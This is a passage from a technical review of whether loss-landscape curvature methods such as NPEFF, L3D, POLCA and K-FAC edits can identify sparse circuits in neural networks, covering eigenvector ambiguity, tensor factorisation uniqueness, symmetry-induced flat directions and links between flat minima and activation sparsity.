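K-FAC's independence assumption causes two kinds of error. It can give a component the wrong curvature, and so the wrong place in the memorisation edit's ranking, without changing the component's direction. It also forces every component to be a rank-one matrix built from separately calculated eigenvectors, which better curvature estimates can't fix. Ignoring interactions between matrices rules out components that span several layers. It doesn't change the estimated effect of a small edit to one matrix, but it could make the estimate wrong for edits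 to several matrices at once, like those Merullo and colleagues made.

For POLCA, the main question is how much the residual term matters, and Meterez and colleagues provide indirect evidence. At ten points in training, they replaced their model with a version whose logits were linear in the weights, which removes the residual term, and continued training. From the halfway point, the simplified model predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10% for only 1.0–2.3% of the training run. From the 90% mark, it did so for 10% of the run, the longest period they tested. This suggests that the residual term matters less late in training, so POLCA's late directions may resemble those of the average Fisher matrix more than its early ones do. However, a direction can have a large residual term even if training hardly moves along it, so the experiment does not prove this.

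The clearest evidence that M affects the components is the large difference in label-only components between NPEFF and G-NPEFF on CLINC150, because both use the same factorisation on the same examples. L3D differs from NPEFF in both M and the constraints on its components, so comparing them wouldn't show which difference mattered. Running NPEFF's factorisation with L3D's M would isolate the effect of M.

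## Does loss geometry reveal sparse circuits?

Accurate curvature estimates help researchers find circuits only if the network has separable circuits. Most of these methods assume that it does, and that the circuits are sparse. But "sparse" can mean that each input uses few mechanisms, that each mechanism involves few weights, or that each feature interacts with few others. A network can have any one of these properties without the others.

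### Three meanings of sparsity

L3D assumes that each input uses few mechanisms, so it keeps only a tenth of its coefficients. Chrisman and colleagues also expect these mechanisms to have low rank, because each handles only a few features. But a low-rank component can still involve many weights. In a 250-by-250 matrix, 500 numbers can specify a rank-one component that changes all 62,500 weights.

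Only one step of NPEFF assumes that each mechanism involves few weights. That step uses compressed sensing to turn a shortened direction back into a change to the weights. Matena and Raffel argue that large models have more weights than they need, so the gradients for many weights are always tiny. They expect a single behaviour to involve even fewer weights. But even a simple mechanism can need many weights. If it depends on a direction that combines all 960 dimensions of the activations, every neuron that takes this direction as input needs 960 nonzero weights.

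The Local Interaction Basis assumes that features in neighbouring layers have few interactions. On a single input, singular value decomposition gives the fewest possible interactions, because it turns the Jacobian between the layers into a diagonal matrix. But the Jacobian varies from input to input, and usually no single basis makes the Jacobians for all inputs diagonal. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the decomposition to all the Jacobians stacked together, which they describe as a guess at the best basis.

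Some networks are sparse in only one of these ways. For example, a network that squares 100 separate inputs has few interactions, but it uses 100 mechanisms at once if all the inputs are always active.

### Why averaging hides overlapping mechanisms

Suppose that mechanism j has a direction hⱼ of length 1, that the network uses it on a share pⱼ of inputs, and that it contributes a curvature of sⱼ on each of them. If the mechanisms that an input uses affect the prediction independently, the Fisher matrix for that input is the sum of sⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ over those mechanisms. Each term appears on a share pⱼ of the inputs, so the average Fisher matrix is

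F̄ = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

If the directions are all perpendicular, multiplying F̄ by one of them, hₖ, removes every other term and leaves

F̄hₖ = pₖsₖ hₖ

Each mechanism is then an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is its frequency multiplied by its sensitivity. If these products all differ, the eigenvectors are unique and a researcher can identify the mechanisms from them. If two products are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane containing those two mechanisms are also eigenvectors.

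Even in this ideal case, frequency and sensitivity are hard to tell apart, because the eigenvalue depends only on their product. Merullo and colleagues find memorised text using the dilution that occurs when pⱼ is tiny.

Eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so they can't match mechanisms that overlap, such as two mechanisms in a plane at 0 and 60 degrees.

| Frequency × sensitivity | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalues |
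|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 30° and 120° | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.05 | 2.6° and 92.6° | 0.513 and 0.037 |

With equal weights, neither eigenvector is close to a mechanism. If each input uses only one mechanism and the two mechanisms have the same sensitivity, a step along either eigenvector affects both kinds of input equally, so the network seems to use both directions on every input. Two perpendicular mechanisms at 30 and 120 degrees, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, would give exactly the same matrix.

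With unequal weights, the top eigenvector nearly matches the common mechanism's direction, but the second is 32.6 degrees away from the rare mechanism's direction. Even so, if the two mechanisms are equally sensitive, a step along the second eigenvector has about 340 times as much effect on inputs that use the rare mechanism as on inputs that use the common one. A step along the rare mechanism's own direction has only four times as much. An intervention that mainly affects one mechanism is therefore weak evidence that its direction matches that mechanism's. The same caution applies to NPEFF's perturbation tests, in which Matena and Raffel removed most of the overlap between components before changing the weights.

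More data wouldn't remove the ambiguity, which remains even when the average is exact. If B is the matrix whose columns are √(pⱼsⱼ)hⱼ, then F̄ = BBᵀ. Multiplying B by any rotation Q gives a different set of directions with the same average, since (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BBᵀ.

### What separate matrices add

A method that keeps the matrices for different inputs separate can often recover the same two mechanisms. Suppose that two inputs use both of them, in different proportions:

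F₁ = 3h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ

F₂ = h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ

Subtracting t times F₂ from F₁ gives (3 − t)h₁h₁ᵀ + (1 − t)h₂h₂ᵀ, which has rank one only when t is 1 or 3. The difference equals 2h₁h₁ᵀ at t = 1 and −2h₂h₂ᵀ at t = 3. A researcher who knew only the two matrices could therefore find both directions by solving for the values of t that make the determinant zero, even though the directions are 60 degrees apart.

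With more inputs, the matrices form a three-way table of numbers, with two dimensions for the weights and one for the inputs. Matena and Raffel point out that NPEFF is a variant of INDSCAL, a method from psychometrics for factoring such tables. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a condition under which the factorisation is unique, apart from the order and scale of the components. Let R be the number of mechanisms, and let k(H) be the largest number for which every set of k(H) directions is linearly independent. Define k(C) in the same way for the columns of the coefficient table, which has a row for each input and a column for each mechanism. An exact factorisation is unique if

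2k(H) + k(C) ≥ 2R + 2

In the example, R, k(H) and k(C) are all 2, so both sides of the condition equal 6. If both inputs had used the mechanisms in the same proportion, k(C) would be 1 and the condition would fail. The two matrices would then be multiples of each other, so together they would be no more informative than their average.

The theorem also allows some superposition. In n dimensions, the condition holds for up to 2n − 2 mechanisms if the directions have no special relation to each other and the inputs vary enough. NPEFF's shortened rows have 8,192 entries, so the limit is 16,382 mechanisms, whereas an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has only 8,192 perpendicular eigenvectors.

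This is a strong argument for keeping the matrices separate, but it doesn't depend on sparsity. Both inputs in the example used both mechanisms, and varying the proportions was enough to identify the mechanisms. So even a perfect, unique factorisation wouldn't show that each input needs only a few mechanisms.

The argument also assumes that the active mechanisms affect the prediction independently, which is impossible when there are only two possible answers. Each example's Fisher matrix then has rank one, and a sum of terms hₖhₖᵀ with positive coefficients has rank one only if all the directions are parallel. An exact fit would therefore give each example a single direction, however many mechanisms contributed to the prediction. More generally, with C possible answers, at most C − 1 independent directions can fit one example exactly. Averaging over inputs, which NPEFF doesn't do, can reduce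 the problem, because the missing cross terms cancel if two mechanisms push the prediction the same way on some inputs and opposite ways on others.

This might partly explain why NPEFF's coefficients varied more between random seeds on SST2, which has two answers, than on CLINC150, which has 151. Another possible explanation is that SST2 has fewer factors to find. Kruskal's theorem can't settle the matter, because it applies only to exact fits and NPEFF's components leave much of each matrix unexplained.

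### Flat directions without sparse circuits

If each input uses few mechanisms, the loss on that input should be flat in most directions. But flat directions have several other causes, so finding them doesn't show that each input uses few mechanisms.

One cause is symmetry, meaning that different weights compute the same function. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, start with a linear network that computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ and W₁ with MW₁, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and three outputs, M has 400 entries, so 400 of the 460 independent directions are flat. The other 60 match the 60 entries of the product W₂W₁. If the weights are random, 87% of this network's directions are flat even though it isn't sparse in any of the three senses.

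Kühn and Rosenow then gradually turned the linear network into a ReLU network by shrinking the neurons' negative outputs by a fraction ε, which they raised from 0 to 1. Most of the flat directions gained curvature in proportion to ε², but their eigenvalues stayed well below the large ones. The 20 directions that rescale a single neuron stayed exactly flat.

A three-layer image classifier with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, showed a similar pattern. Removing its nonlinearities and ignoring directions in which the inputs barely vary gave a linear network with only 900 curved directions. Symmetries accounted for 383,232 of its 409,980 flat directions, and the nearly constant inputs accounted for the rest. All but nine of the original classifier's 900 most sharply curved directions lay almost entirely outside the linear network's flat directions.

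The evidence is strongest for these curved directions, because the flat directions of the linear network make up 99.8% of the space and even a random direction would lie almost entirely among them. Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the images to give 100 input directions the same variance, and the separation was less sharp without this step. The classifier was small and only 53% accurate, so we don't know how well the explanation carries over to large transformers. Still, the result shows that a network can have a huge number of near-zero eigenvalues without any sparse circuits.

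Unused capacity is another cause, for example when a layer's activations span fewer dimensions than the layer has. In their work on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay pushes the weights that read the unused dimensions toward zero. But weight decay depends only on the total squared size of the weights, which rotating the coordinates doesn't change, so it removes the weights along an unused direction without favouring individual weights of exactly zero.

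Confident predictions also flatten the loss, even along directions that the model uses. But these causes of flatness would matter little if researchers looked only for directions that are flat on some inputs and curved on others. Braun and colleagues describe the vectors their method finds this way, as degenerate over part of the data. They contrast their method with a version of the learning coefficient that requires the researcher to choose the part of the data in advance.

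But even a dense computation can have different flat directions on different inputs. If the logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights affect the predictions on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The loss on input (1, 1) is flat along the weight direction (1, −1), and the loss on input (1, −1) is flat along (1, 1), so a factorisation would return two components, one for each input. This description fails when we add a third input, such as (1, 0.5), because the loss on that input varies along a different direction from either component.

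Components found on some inputs therefore need to be tested on new ones. Matena and Raffel did this with 2,048 components. The reconstruction error on held-out examples was 0.36 on SST2 and 0.39 on CLINC150, only slightly higher than the 0.32 on both datasets for the examples used to find the directions. This is good evidence that the sensitive directions recur, although near-copies in the data could explain some of the result. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on what the model has learned.

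### Rescaling the weights

Curvature also depends on how a network divides its computation between layers. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this point in 2017 to challenge the idea that flat minima generalise better. Suppose a network computes a · ReLU(bx), the input and the correct output are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. The top eigenvector also changes, from weighting a and b equally to pointing almost entirely along b.

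Rescaling doesn't affect every use of curvature, since the number of zero eigenvalues stays the same here, but it does affect whether two mechanisms are perpendicular. If a weight grows by a factor of t, its gradient shrinks by the same factor. Suppose two mechanisms have gradients along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and rescaling multiplies the second weight by 1.73. The gradients then lie along (1, 0.577) and (1, −0.577), which are 60 degrees apart. If both mechanisms count equally in the average curvature, its eigenvectors now align with the two individual weights, and neither is a mechanism.

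Rescaling the weights has less effect on an exact factorisation of per-example matrices. It changes each component in the same way on every input, so the new matrices still have an exact factorisation, and each component still applies to the same inputs. NPEFF loses some of this advantage because it minimises squared error and divides each matrix by its norm, both of which depend on the scale of the weights. The Local Interaction Basis largely avoids the problem by scaling all its activation directions to a variance of 1 before comparing them. The top eigenvectors in POLCA and the ranking in the K-FAC edit have no similar correction for scale.

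In practice, weight decay partly constrains the scale. It penalises a² + b², which for a fixed product ab is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. Extreme cases like a = 10 and b = 0.1 are therefore unlikely after long training with weight decay. The objection is more serious when comparing networks trained in different ways than when making comparisons within one network.

### Does a wide basin mean few features?

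A more optimistic argument from 2022 links the width of a basin in the loss landscape to the number of features the network uses. In their work on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues make a version of this argument by counting the flat directions that appear when a layer's activations span fewer dimensions than the layer has.

The fewer independent variables a network represents, the more flat directions its loss has and the wider its basin. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 50 neurons has 5,000 weights. If its inputs vary in only ten dimensions, at most 500 directions in weight space can be curved and at least 4,500 are flat.

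The argument is sound, but it concerns only the number of dimensions the features occupy. Ten always-active features leave as many flat directions as 50 rarely active features superposed in ten dimensions. A wide basin therefore doesn't show that each input uses few mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that a suitable choice of basis removes at least one interaction for every flat direction that comes from a linear relation between activations, or from neurons that are always active together. For example, suppose two neurons that are always active together both read two earlier features, one with weights of 2 and 1 and the other with weights of 1 and 1. While the neurons are on, combining their outputs can recover the two original features. Each new variable then depends on one feature instead of two, which removes two of the four interactions.

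The gain is smaller than it looks, because if the next layer originally read only the first neuron, it now has to read both new variables, which adds an interaction. Whether the neurons are on can also still depend on both earlier features. This might be one reason the Local Interaction Basis made so little difference on GPT-2, though the paper that introduced it attributes this to superposition.

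### Flat minima and sparse activations

Researchers have also asked whether training that favours flat minima makes networks sparser. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that large training steps can make the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. The loss stops falling for a while, but the noise in training keeps moving the weights toward sparser solutions. The longer they trained with large steps, the sparser the representations became.

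*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) studied training that avoids sharp minima by measuring the loss after a harmful change to the weights. In several kinds of image model, and in models trained on images with captions, the features occupied fewer dimensions than after ordinary training. Reducing the number of dimensions directly did not improve generalisation, so low rank seems to be a side effect of the training method rather than the reason it helps. Low rank is also different from sparsity, since packing the same features into fewer dimensions increases superposition.

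The most direct claim concerns neurons that output exactly zero. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argued that neurons must become inactive during training for the network to become robust to small changes in its weights and activations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues derived an exact formula in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026). They measure flatness by the mean squared length of the loss gradient, with lower values meaning a flatter loss. This measure equals the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix.

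For one input, the gradient for the weights into a ReLU neuron is zero if the neuron is off. If it is on, the squared length of the gradient is ‖x‖²g², where x is the layer's input and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. Adding up the neurons and averaging over the data gives

average number of active neurons = mean squared gradient / average of ‖x‖²g² over active neurons

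For example, suppose ‖x‖² is 4 and two neurons are on, with g equal to 0.1 and 0.3. The squared gradient is 4 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.4, the average per active neuron is 0.2, and their ratio is 2. For transformers, Peng and colleagues apply the formula as if each token had its own copy of the weights.

The formula is always true, so it can't show that flatness causes sparsity. If both values of g double, the mean squared gradient quadruples, but the same two neurons stay on. Peng and colleagues also found that this measure rose while an image transformer was training, which means the loss became less flat. The activations became sparser because the denominator rose even faster. They say they have no theoretical explanation for these trends.

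Peng and colleagues succeeded in increasing sparsity, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of flatness. They added extra biases to strengthen the noise in training, kept the inputs to the MLP blocks large, and changed the activation function. In an image transformer, the share of active neurons on test images fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%. In a language model, the share of active neurons fell from 29.9% to 18.0%. They attribute part of the gain in the image model to the larger inputs, which raised the denominator while the flatness measure stayed about the same. They trained each model only once because of the computing needed.

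In another experiment, they designed activation functions whose flat sections had nonzero outputs. After training, at least 70% of the derivatives in most MLP blocks were zero, although at least 70% of the activations in most layers were nonzero. Training therefore seems to favour neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input, whether or not their outputs are zero. A gradient method would count such a neuron as unused, but removing it would also remove a constant that later layers might depend on.

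Even with ordinary ReLUs, having few active neurons doesn't imply having few active mechanisms, because a mechanism can span many neurons and share them with other mechanisms. Networks trained to keep most of their weights at zero would allow a better test. Researchers could trace the circuits through the few remaining connections, then check whether NPEFF or L3D finds the same circuits from curvature or gradients alone.
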